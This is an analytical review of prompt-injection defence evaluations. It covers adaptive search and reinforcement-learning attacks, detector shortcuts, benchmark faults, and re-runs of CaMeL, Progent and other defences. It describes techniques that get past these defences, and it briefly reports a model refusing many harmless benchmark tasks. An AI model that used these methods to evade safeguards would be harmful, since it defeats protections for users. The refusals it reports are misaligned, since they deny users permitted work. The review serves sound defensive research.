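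Automated search can succeed much more often than fixed attacks against the same defence. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences with fixed attacks and with programs that rewrite an injection after each failure. One defence, SecOPD, trains a model to behave as it would if the injection were absent. On the model Qwen3.6-27B, only 11 of 2,100 fixed attacks (0.52%) got past it. If all 2,100 were independent, the 95% interval would extend only to about 0.9%. Yet a search called GENETIC, with up to 248 attempts per task, succeeded on 30% of tasks.

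Part of this difference comes from the choice of tasks. He and colleagues chose 40 AgentDojo task pairs for the searches because fixed attacks had already succeeded on them against an undefended Qwen3-4B. They describe the results as a stress test, not an estimate for all tasks. But the interval calculated from the fixed attacks did not indicate how the defence would perform under search.

A search doesn't establish the worst case either. On GPT-OSS-20B without any added defence, a search called TAP succeeded on 50% of the 40 pairs and one called GENETIC on 92.5%, with about 250 attempts each. A tester who had used only TAP would have seriously underestimated the danger. A fairly small model, with 4 billion parameters, wrote the attacks, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger budget might produce more successes. Finding a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a search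 that fails may have missed one because of its method or budget.

### How many different attacks?

A vendor might advertise that it hardened an agent against thousands of successful attacks. In its article on the *PIPETTE* study, Help Net Security suggests asking how many distinct techniques those attacks covered. Two injections that use the same trick in different words are likely to succeed or fail together, like two runs of one scenario, so a large collection of attacks may have a small effective sample size.

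He et al. examined whether training on a larger collection of attacks produces a stronger defence. They used two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, in which a language model learns by trial and reward to write injections. Both tools attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 task pairs from AgentDyn, a benchmark that extends AgentDojo. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

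The team then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, rewarding it for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They tested both copies on the 40 AgentDojo pairs with one fixed attack and the two searches, and reported the highest of the three success rates for each copy. Attacks succeeded on 19 of the 40 pairs against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks, and on 11 against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection.

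He and colleagues attribute the gap at least partly to repetition. A tool that finds a working trick can keep earning rewards by reusing it on other tasks. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, which a tool can increase without changing the trick.

To check this explanation, the team had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, and reduced the descriptions to a list of strategies. Another language model then scored how well the list explained a set of attacks that the tools had not produced, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.2. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the first two of nine stages, although its count of successful attacks continued to grow. The team has not compared the language model's scores with human judgments.

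The difference between 19 and 11 is also uncertain. If the two results came from separate samples of 40, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 39. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.11, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 11% of the time if the choice of collection made no difference.

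Both copies faced the same 40 pairs, however, so a paired test is more suitable. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* uses McNemar's exact test for such comparisons. The test counts only the pairs on which the two copies had different outcomes. If attackers hijacked only the RL-Hammer copy on c pairs, they must have hijacked only the PISmith copy on c + 8. The p-value is 0.008 if c is 0 and 0.20 if c is 11, the highest c can be. It is below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if c is 2 or less. He and colleagues do not report results for each pair, so the p-value could be anywhere in this range. *NetInjectBench* does report how often the outcomes of two defences differed. In 24 of its scenarios, a defence that used a language model as a judge failed and the policy gate did not, and the reverse never happened.

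Even a paired test would treat the 40 pairs as independent, but they share only 17 attacker goals, and all ten Slack pairs have the same one. The study also reports no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the results would change if the team trained again on the same attacks. The PISmith copy completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks and the RL-Hammer copy completed 53, so some of the RL-Hammer copy's apparent resistance may come from doing less overall.

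He and colleagues repeated the comparison with another model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a second training method that has the model imitate recorded correct actions:

| Model and training method | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
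| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differences are only one or two pairs, so the experiment does not firmly establish that PISmith's attacks train a worse defence. The Llama results also provide little evidence about size, because the collections were nearly equal, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks. On Qwen3-4B, however, PISmith's 2,850 additional attacks brought no clear gain under either training method, which is good reason to doubt that a larger collection guarantees a better defence.

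A large collection is not harmful in itself. The team's own tool, which receives an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new strategy, collected 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than either of the others. Training on them with rewards reduced the number of hijacked pairs to 8 of 40, and the tool's collections led to the fewest hijacked pairs in all four comparisons. These results fit the idea that variety matters, but the advantage over RL-Hammer in the first comparison is only three pairs. He and colleagues note that the tools also differed in the size of their collections and in how they sampled attacks.

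## Re-examining released records and test sets

When a team releases the decisions its defence made during a test, others can check the published figures without running the defence again. They can also check whether the test set was fair. The most detailed example is an audit of the layered defence CASCADE by its own developers, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş.

CASCADE screens text before it reaches an agent. A rule engine checks for suspicious patterns, and a semantic stage measures how closely the text resembles a set of reference texts. A policy stage combines the results and allows the text, denies it or refers it to a person. In one configuration, the language model Llama 3 also reviews some of the referred texts. The team put 5,000 texts through three configurations and recorded every decision. According to their labels, 3,479 were malicious and 1,521 were harmless.

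### One set of decisions, two false-positive rates

CASCADE can refer a text to a person, so its error rates depend on whether referrals count as positives. The table shows the results both ways. The detection rate is the share of malicious texts that CASCADE flags.

| Configuration | Denied | Referred | Detection rate, counting referrals | False-positive rate, counting referrals | Detection rate, denials only | False-positive rate, denials only |
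|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rule engine alone | 2,216 | 0 | 61.05% | 6.05% | 61.05% | 6.05% |
| Pipeline without Llama 3 | 51 | 3,424 | 94.77% | 11.70% | 0.80% | 1.51% |
| Pipeline with Llama 3 | 1,543 | 1,932 | 94.77% | 11.70% | 42.28% | 4.73% |

Without Llama 3, the pipeline denied 23 of the 1,521 harmless texts and referred another 155 to a person. If both count as errors, the false-positive rate is 178/1,521, or 11.70%. If only denials count, it is 23/1,521, or 1.51%. Either figure is defensible, as long as the detection rate treats referrals the same way. The 1.51% can't be paired with the 94.77% detection rate, which counts referrals, because the pipeline denied only 28 malicious texts and referred the rest of those it detected.

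In total, the pipeline referred 68.5% of the texts. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş think a rate like this would rule the configuration out of most deployments. But the rate depends on the traffic, and about 70% of the test texts were malicious, while most real messages are not. The pipeline referred about 10% of the harmless texts, so a company that received almost no attacks could expect a rate closer to 10%, which would still leave a lot to read in a busy mailbox.

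Adding Llama 3 does not change the detection and false-positive rates that count referrals, but it moves 1,492 texts from referral to denial, 1,443 of them malicious. A reader who saw only those rates would conclude that Llama 3 did nothing except add about 2.5 seconds per review. Llama 3 also judged 90 referred texts not to be malicious, but the policy stage ignored those verdicts. Accepting them would have removed 57 false alarms and let through 33 more malicious texts.

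### Texts that gave away their own labels

The audit also found that much of the test set was easier than it looked, because a defence could classify most records by their opening text alone. In 3,281 of the 5,000 records (65.6%), the text begins with one of five fixed wrappers that imitate a tool call. Four of these wrappers appear only around malicious texts, and the fifth appears only around harmless ones. The four malicious wrappers also contain attack phrases of their own. Adding wrappers is a common way to enlarge a test set, and almost all the wrapped texts also appear elsewhere in this set without one.

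A program could therefore flag anything that starts with one of those four wrappers and ignore the text inside. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş calculated that this program would detect 72.84% of the malicious texts with no false alarms. CASCADE's rule engine alone, which uses 93 patterns, detects fewer malicious texts and raises some false alarms.

Many texts appear both with and without a wrapper, so the team could measure the wrapper's effect directly. In 747 harmless pairs, the pipeline flagged 21.2% of the texts without a wrapper and 3.2% with one. In 2,493 malicious pairs, the wrapper raised detection from 86.0% to 98.0%. In both cases, it pushed decisions towards the correct label.

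On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, the pipeline detected 85.84% of attacks and had a false-positive rate of 21.13%, nearly double the headline figure. These results may still overstate CASCADE's performance, because the team had no separate test set and chose the thresholds using the same corpus. Of the 561 distinct reference texts for the semantic stage, 412 also appear in that corpus. Among malicious texts without wrappers, the pipeline detected 92.41% of those that were also reference texts and 83.18% of the others.

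The 5,000 records also provide less evidence than 5,000 independent tests would, because copies, like repeated runs of one scenario, are not independent. Grouping each text with its duplicates and wrapped versions leaves 1,286 groups. When the team allowed for this, the 95% interval for the 11.70% false-positive rate widened from 10.2–13.4% to 9.6–13.9%. This change is small compared with the effect of the wrappers, which no confidence interval would have revealed.

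### The system that ran was not the one described

The team compared CASCADE's rule engine alone with the full pipeline to find out what each part contributed. But the test script loaded two different rule engines. On the same 5,000 texts, the standalone engine flagged 2,216 and the one inside the pipeline flagged 3,707. The rise in detection from 61% to 95% therefore can't be attributed to the semantic stage.

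In the records, the main effect of CASCADE's later stages was to correct the rule engine's false alarms. The engine inside the pipeline flagged 52.66% of harmless texts, and the later stages reduced that to 11.70%. They also detected some additional attacks. This differs from CASCADE's description, which suggests a precise rule engine with a semantic stage to catch what the rules miss.

The denials also had unexpected causes. According to the documentation, CASCADE denies a text when its combined score reaches a threshold, but this happened only 24 times, always within the first 48 texts. The program that supplies the threshold uses different values during a warm-up period of 50 requests. As a result, the pipeline denied 12 malicious texts early in the run but only referred identical copies later. A second team that shuffled the texts could get different denials from the same code.

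The other 27 denials came from an output guard, which is meant to stop an agent's response from leaking passwords and other secrets. The test included no responses, so the pipeline gave the guard the first 100 characters of each incoming text instead. The guard reacted to words such as "password" and denied 23 harmless texts, including a question about resetting a forgotten password. These denials produce the 1.51% false-positive rate, which therefore does not measure how well CASCADE recognises injections.

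The records also revealed errors in two earlier versions of the paper. One error, in the first preprint, was confusing the rule engine with the whole system. This wasn't visible in the summary statistics, and the team found it only by comparing the decisions text by text.

### What the records can and cannot settle

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş drew up a ten-item checklist for reports on detectors with several stages. It covers four matters:

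- **Decisions.** Authors should state how they convert each outcome into an error or a success, and report how many texts the detector refers and how often its denials are correct.
- **Test texts.** They should break results down by the origin of the texts, link altered texts to their originals, and check for duplicates and overlap with the detector's own reference material. They should also test a simple program that reads only the wrappers or other traces of how the set was made.
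- **Execution.** They should show that the configurations they compare share the same components, say whether earlier inputs affect later decisions, and release each decision with the score and thresholds behind it.
- **Tuning.** They should explain how they chose the thresholds and on which data.

This requires no additional experiment and would have caught the problems above. The team has published the test set, the decisions and the scripts, so outsiders can recompute the counts without calling a model.

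Re-examination is limited to what the original test logged. CASCADE's code contains four different values for the referral threshold. The audit team worked out from two clusters in the recorded scores that 0.36 was the one in use, but could not recover the later denial threshold because nobody had logged the combined score. The records also cannot show how CASCADE would treat a new attack, since the test included no adaptive ones. The audit is a much more thorough check of the report on CASCADE than of the protection CASCADE provides.

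The audit is also not independent. The people who built the system chose what to look for, and they may have missed other errors. Their findings are still fairly credible, because most make CASCADE look worse and others can check them against the published records.

### Shortcuts in larger collections

CASCADE's wrappers are an extreme case, but detectors can also learn shortcuts from ordinary public datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts and trained simple classifiers to recognise malicious texts from a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading. The classifiers were scored by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random malicious text above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

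With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test texts came from the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one dataset at a time and tested the classifier on it. Across four models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. The usual precaution of testing on unseen texts did not prevent inflated scores when those texts came from the training datasets, because the classifier could still recognise their source.

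Another classifier identified which dataset a text came from 96.6% of the time. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious texts and five only harmless ones, so a text's source was often enough to tell whether it was malicious. The problem also affected datasets that contained both kinds of text. In five of these, the malicious-text classifier's accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 points when it had not trained on the dataset. Some of the fall may reflect unfamiliar kinds of attack as well as lost shortcuts, but a company that installs a detector will face both.

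Holding out a dataset is harder when a detector is built on a language model that someone else trained. *Gate AI* (2026) warns that public prompt injection datasets almost certainly appear in the training data of modern models. A team can exclude a dataset from its own training and still test on texts that the underlying model was trained on.

Wrong labels are a separate problem, and they can spread from one dataset to the next. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, reuses its source datasets' labels without rechecking them and acknowledges that some errors may remain. CASCADE's test set inherited its labels in the same way. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read eight of CASCADE's false positives, they found one text that was labelled harmless but openly asked for software to hijack a vehicle, so CASCADE had been right to flag it. Eight texts are too few to estimate how common such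 errors are.

### Attacks that fail without a defence

A correctly labelled attack may still be too weak to hijack a model. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested this by placing 210 injections in documents and asking two undefended models to summarise the documents. The injections succeeded 41% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B and 43% of the time against a smaller version. Success varied greatly by type. Instructions to replace text with emoji always worked, but instructions to reverse the text worked once in 13 attempts in a smaller sample.

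Weak attacks make a defence look better than it is. On this set, 59% of attacks would fail against a defence that did nothing. Weak attacks also make a perfect score less convincing. If a defence stopped all 210 injections, the formula for zero successes would give an upper bound of 1.4% on the attack success rate. But only about 86 of those injections would have worked on Qwen2.5-7B without a defence. Counting just those raises the bound to 3.4%, even if every attempt is independent. A report should therefore give the attack success rate without the defence, on the same model and attacks.

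Biswas also checked whether detectors are better at catching the injections that work, and found no sign that they are. Of the injections that the detector ProtectAI-v2 missed, 38% worked on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 46% of those it caught. For the larger of two versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, the figures were 44% and 37%. The confidence intervals overlap, and the samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. But ProtectAI-v2 missed 64% of the working injections and 68% of all injections, so including injections that didn't work barely affected its miss rate.

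Biswas reached these results after discarding three earlier attempts. In the first, he scored injected instructions without the document that would surround them in a real attack. In the second, he trained a detector that flagged nearly every unfamiliar document, whether or not it contained an injection. In the third, he used all the attacks in the public dataset BIPIA, many of which were ordinary requests, such as to recommend a book. A detector is arguably right not to flag such a request, but the test counted this as a miss. All three attempts produced plausible numbers, and he found the faults only by looking at what the detectors were scoring.

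The 41% figure should not be applied to other tests. It comes from two small models and one source of documents, and a language model judged success for some types of attack. The median document input was 19 tokens long, much shorter than most business emails. Stronger models may resist more of these injections, or they may carry out more of them because they are more capable.

### Faults in public benchmarks

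A fault in a shared benchmark can affect the results of every defence tested on it. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found faults in three such benchmarks while testing their own defence.

In AgentDojo, some injections overwrite information that the agent needs. One user task is to pay a bill, but the attacker's text replaces the items and amounts on it, so even an agent that ignores the injection can't finish. Some checks are also too strict. If the user asks the agent to send Alice an article summary, the check requires her inbox to contain exactly one new message. An agent that sends her the correct summary and one other message fails.

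Agent Security Bench has a more basic fault. The agent is supposed to choose its tools, but the benchmark adds the attacker's tool even if the agent did not choose it, then counts any use of that tool as a successful attack. Its measure of usefulness is also weak because it checks only whether the agent called certain tools, in any order. Llama 3.3 70B got a perfect score by calling every tool available. InjecAgent, the third benchmark, does not measure usefulness at all, and some of its attacks could pass for legitimate content. Most of its attacks are also too weak for newer models. Only 8.3% of the basic attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o.

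Bhagwatkar and colleagues moved AgentDojo's injections so that they no longer destroy needed information, and rewrote the strict checks. In Agent Security Bench, they let the agent choose freely from all the tools, including the attacker's, but did not change the measure of usefulness. The table shows how these changes affected agents without a defence.

| Benchmark and model | Measure | Original | Repaired |
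|---|---|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Utility under attack | 60.87% | 72.19% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Attack success rate | 34.22% | 34.32% |
| Agent Security Bench, GPT-4o | Attack success rate | 67.50% | 9.25% |
| Agent Security Bench, Llama 3.3 70B | Attack success rate | 62.58% | 52.92% |
| Agent Security Bench, Qwen3-8B | Attack success rate | 13.92% | 10.75% |

The AgentDojo faults thus made agents look less useful under attack but hardly affected the attack success rate. The team concludes that most of the original attack success on Agent Security Bench came from the benchmark itself. This is true of GPT-4o, but the rate for Llama 3.3 70B fell by less than ten points. The drop may have been small because Llama tends to call every tool, so it would call the attacker's tool even without being hijacked. The team recommends its repaired AgentDojo and advises researchers to stop using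 the other two benchmarks.

The re-analysis also misreports a figure. Its summary gives 73.58% as GPT-4o's original attack success rate on Agent Security Bench without a defence. In the detailed results, that figure is for an agent with a prompting defence, and the undefended rate is 67.50%. The conclusion still holds, but readers could find the error only because the team published both sets of results.

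### A near-perfect score from a simple defence

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a defence called the Sanitizer. It gives each tool result and the user's request to a language model, which removes anything that looks like an injection and passes on the rest. It needs no training and uses the same short instructions on every benchmark. With GPT-4o, it reduced the attack success rate to zero on AgentDojo and on a version of τ-bench with added attacks, and to 0.3% on InjecAgent's basic attacks. On the original Agent Security Bench, the rate was still 16.33%, partly because some of the attacker's tools do nothing harmful and there is no reason for the Sanitizer to remove them. *Indirect Prompt Injections* nevertheless claims "perfect security" on all four benchmarks, though its abstract on the NeurIPS website more accurately claims either 0% or the lowest rate among the defences compared.

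This security came with a loss of benign utility on AgentDojo, where GPT-4o fell from 83% to 74% in the main results and to 68% in the detailed ones. The Sanitizer appeared to help under attack, raising utility from 61% to 68%, but on the repaired AgentDojo it raised utility under attack only from 72% to 73%.

Near-zero rates could mean that the Sanitizer is excellent or that the benchmark attacks are easy to spot. To find out, the team attacked the Sanitizer in three stages on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, moving to the next stage only when an attack failed. AgentDojo's own attack never succeeded. Templates that disguised the injection as trustworthy background information succeeded in 12.5% of cases. A language model with information about the defence then rewrote the failed attacks over ten rounds, which raised the total to 30%. The same procedure succeeded in 75.5% of cases against PromptArmor,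 compared with 8% for AgentDojo's attack alone.

The repairs to AgentDojo could not have revealed this weakness, because the repaired version still uses the old attacks, which almost never succeed against the Sanitizer. The 30% may also be too low, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues designed both the Sanitizer and the attack.

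## Running published defences again

Several teams have rerun other people's defences with new models, test cases or attacks. How much their results differ from the original ones depends a good deal on what they changed. One defence, run on a much weaker model, did nearly as well as its developers had reported. The attack success rate against another rose from 2% to 96%.

### Progent on a weaker model

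In Progent, a language model can use the user's request to write a policy for tool calls, then revise the policy as tool results come in. Progent's developers tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that in the developers' revised evaluation, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%.

Praneeth Narisetty and three colleagues at the security firm LaunchSafe ran Progent's code on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, for *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They paired the first eight user tasks in each of AgentDojo's banking, Slack and office settings with every injection task in that setting, for a total of 160 cases. They left out the travel setting because the small model fell into very long loops on it. The small model also wrote the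 policies, a job GPT-4o did in the developers' tests. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Utility under attack, no defence | Utility under attack, Progent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
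| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The adaptive attack was a single hand-written template aimed at the model that revises the policy. It presented the attacker's action as routine so that the policy model might permit it. The average success rate did not rise, but this is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attacks. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. The study did not test this by running the same template against an undefended agent. If the template seldom hijacks an undefended agent, Progent did little to keep the success rate at 2.6%.

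The percentages correspond to 17 successes in 480 attacks with AgentDojo's standard attack and 13 in 480 with the adaptive one. Each set of 480 is three passes over the same 160 cases at temperature zero, so the difference is far too small to rank the two attacks. The office setting doesn't help compare them, because the small model never carried out an injection there, even without a defence. For example, when asked to count and summarise appointments, it read the injected text and answered only the question.

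The team lists the weak agent, the small sample, the single defence and the single type of attack as limits. It did not try an attack optimised with access to the model's internals, or one that reaches its goal using only tools the policy permits. LaunchSafe builds its own security products on out-of-band enforcement, so it has an interest in the approach doing well, though not in Progent itself.

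*guardscope* (2026), a paper on which agent actions such controls check, calls this re-run the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor. More accurately, it is the only one by outsiders that *guardscope* found, because Progent's developers had earlier attacked their own policy model and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. The LaunchSafe figures fall in the same range, with a different model and a different attack.

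The two evaluations differ on usefulness. In the developers' tests, utility under attack rose from 54.0% to 61.3% with Progent on. In the re-run it fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A small model may write poorer policies than GPT-4o, causing Progent to block calls that the task requires. It may also cope less well after Progent refuses a call. The team changed the model in both roles at once, so it can't separate these two effects. Narisetty and colleagues add that AgentDyn's developers, who ran Progent and CaMeL on harder and more realistic tasks, also found that the defences had problems assigning policies and blocked legitimate actions.

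### CaMeL when agents call other agents

CaMeL is another out-of-band defence that divides the agent's work between two models. The first reads only the user's request and writes a short program that sets which tools the agent will call. The second reads emails, web pages and other outside material, but it can't call tools, and its answers go back into the program as data. An injected email can therefore distort a summary but can't add a step to the program. The software that runs the program also tracks where each piece of data came from and can apply security policies, such as one against sending private data to people who aren't allowed to read it.

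CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack of the kinds CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded against it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked whether this protection still holds when one agent hands work to another.

CaMeL's protection does not fully survive when agents pass messages to each other. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent gets job applicants' details from a database agent, summarises them and asks a third agent to send the summary to a colleague. All three run CaMeL. The database contains an injection, which the first two agents treat as data. But the coordinating agent includes the summary in its message to the third agent, which treats the whole message as a request from its user. The third agent then writes a program that also emails the applicants'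 details to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more such agents in which at least one tool returns untrusted data. The proof assumes that a user could ask an agent to fetch something with one tool and use the result when calling another. If the second call goes to another agent, the fetched text can become part of that agent's instructions. CaMeL's guarantee still applies to each agent separately, but not to the group as a whole.

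Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of data values. The agent that receives the message plans its work from the instruction alone, and the software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. To test it, the team divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialised agents in each setting and added a coordinating agent. This produced 949 attack cases, which they ran on five models.

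| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The averages depend mostly on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because attacks on the other three models rarely or never succeeded even without CaMeL. The 0.2% is nine successful attacks out of 4,745, and in all nine the injected text had crossed from one agent to another in the way the demonstration showed. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 without a defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the benchmark's attacks rather than immunity to stronger ones. The same caution applies to the zero success rates against multi-CaMeL. Its software inherits a known gap in CaMeL's tracking, which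 can miss data that affects a result only indirectly, and nobody in this study tried to exploit that gap.

The experiments also cover only part of CaMeL. The team ran them without security policies, partly because the results would have depended on which policies it chose. The experiments therefore test whether an injection can add new actions, but not whether it can misuse an action the user requested, for instance by changing an email's contents.

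This study isn't fully independent of CaMeL's developers, because Ilia Shumailov is an author of both papers and the new code builds on existing CaMeL code. The 0% for multi-CaMeL was reported by the people who designed it, so it needs an outside test, like any developer's own result. The 0.2% is the closest to a replication of the original result, and it is more credible because it shows a failure in a defence that Shumailov helped to build.

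Putting CaMeL on each agent reduced the completion rate on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks in industrial asset management, by 21.6 percentage points on average, compared with the seven-point loss its developers reported. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average. Most of the failures occurred because agents had to commit to a program before seeing any data and couldn't add a step if they later found they needed one.

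Agents with CaMeL did reasonably well only after the team described in full what each tool returns, as CaMeL's developers had also done. Anyone who skipped this step would measure an unfairly low utility. Newer models may also react to the benchmark itself. Claude Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, which Peters-Gill and colleagues think may be because AgentDojo looks like a prompt injection test. They counted refusals on 52 of 97 tasks, but that count can't come from the run without CaMeL, because the model completed 69% of the tasks in that run.

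### Old defences on new cases

A second team can also keep the model and the defence and change the test cases. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft, did this in *The Devil is in the Context*, a study of how injections differ. They describe nine properties, such as whether the user can see the injection and whether it tries to alter the agent's long-term memory. They found that most of the nine benchmarks they examined cover a narrow range of these properties. Nineteen of the 144 possible pairings of values for two properties appear in none of the benchmarks.

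The experiment paired each of the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's office setting with one attack drawn at random. A language model then rewrote each case so that the injection took effect only under a stated condition, concerned the same topic as the user's request, and changed the content of the agent's work without adding new actions. The rewriting model received no feedback from the agent or the defences. Another program checked only that each new case had these three properties.

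On the 40 original cases, no attack succeeded in any configuration, even against the undefended agent, which used the recent model GPT-5.6-Luna, so the results did not show which defence was better. On the 40 new cases, seven attacks (17.5%) succeeded against the undefended agent. One (2.5%) succeeded against CaMeL, three (7.5%) against PromptArmor, three (7.5%) against a small detector based on DeBERTa, and eight (20%) against MELON, which looks for injections by running the agent a second time with a different request. Seven attacks also succeeded against Meta SecAlign, which replaces GPT-5.6-Luna instead of protecting it.

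With 40 cases, several of these differences could easily be due to chance. The changes between the original and new cases are clearest for the undefended agent, MELON and Meta SecAlign. A paired test gives a p-value of 0.016 for a rise from zero to seven and 0.008 for a rise from zero to eight. The p-value for PromptArmor's three successes is 0.25, and CaMeL's single success is no evidence that it did worse on the new cases.

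Comparing the defences with the undefended agent on the new cases is harder, because the percentages don't show which attacks succeeded in both configurations. Depending on how many did, the paired p-value is between 0.03 and 0.07 for CaMeL and between 0.13 and 0.34 for PromptArmor. MELON did no better than having no defence. On GPT-5.6-Luna alone, the evidence for CaMeL is borderline and the evidence for PromptArmor is weak.

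The team repeated the experiment with two older models, and there both defences clearly helped:

| Successful attacks on the 40 new cases | GPT-5.6-Luna | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 7 | 10 | 18 |
| CaMeL | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| PromptArmor | 3 | 2 | 5 |

For the two older models, the p-value is below 0.05 in every comparison with the undefended agent, whatever the overlap. More attacks succeed against these models without a defence, so a defence's effect is easier to detect. On Llama, eight attacks succeed with MELON and ten without a defence, which is again no clear improvement.

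CaMeL's low attack success rate came with a heavy loss of utility. On GPT-5.6-Luna, the agent completed 27.5% of the new user tasks with CaMeL and 90% with PromptArmor. On GPT-4o mini, it completed 32.5% with CaMeL and 75% with PromptArmor. Some of CaMeL's apparent security may be a side effect of failing at the tasks, because the injections here try to alter work that the user requested, and an agent that never finishes the work can't deliver the altered version.

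The new cases differ from the old ones in more than difficulty. Chang and colleagues note that the rewriting can change the user's task, the attacker's goal and the test for success, so the shift has no single cause. The harm can also differ, as in one of their illustrations, where an attack that emails out all the user's files becomes one that adds a sentence to the agent's answer. So a 17.5% success rate on the new cases does not mean that attackers could steal data 17.5% of the time.

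Even so, the experiment undermines PromptArmor's perfect score on AgentDojo. This team also got a perfect score on its 40 original cases, and the difference appeared only when somebody wrote injections of a kind that is rare in AgentDojo.

### Attacks tuned to the defence

The largest changes come from adaptive tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions attacked 12 defences. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop users from getting harmful material out of a model. The team generally kept each defence's original benchmark, added some others, and chose whichever type of attack seemed most promising. It also checked by hand that the successful attacks hadn't merely fooled the scoring.

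The attacks were of four broad types, with different access and effort:

- **Gradient methods** use a model's internal values to choose changes to the attack text. The team used one only against RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time, and considers this type unreliable for language models.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model on its own results. The attacking model saw the defended system's output and a score, and had 32 sessions of five attempts for each case.
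- **Search** has a language model rewrite promising attacks repeatedly, using feedback on earlier ones. Against detectors, the feedback included the detector's decision and its confidence score.
- **Human attackers** took part in a contest with over 500 entrants, 40 challenges and US$20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each attempt.

Search succeeded more than 95% of the time against two prompting defences, Spotlighting and a method that repeats the user's request after the outside text. The team had measured attack success rates as low as 1% for these two on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors, Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. StruQ trains a model to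 ignore instructions in data, and reinforcement learning broke it in every case the team tried.

Data Sentinel's original test missed a whole kind of attack. The defence asks a model to repeat a secret word while reading the outside text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks, even when attacks were designed with it in mind. Nasr and colleagues' attacking model learned to redefine the user's task instead of openly replacing it. Data Sentinel missed this attack every time, and the system performed the injected task about as accurately as an undefended one.

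People in the contest collectively beat every challenge, while automated search beat 69% of a selected set of them. The effort was unequal, since hundreds of people were competing against one automated method. The contest also produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 69 on MELON, but it's impossible to tell which defence was harder to beat without knowing the number of attempts. The team also warns against ranking the 12 defences by its percentages, because the benchmarks and attacks differed.

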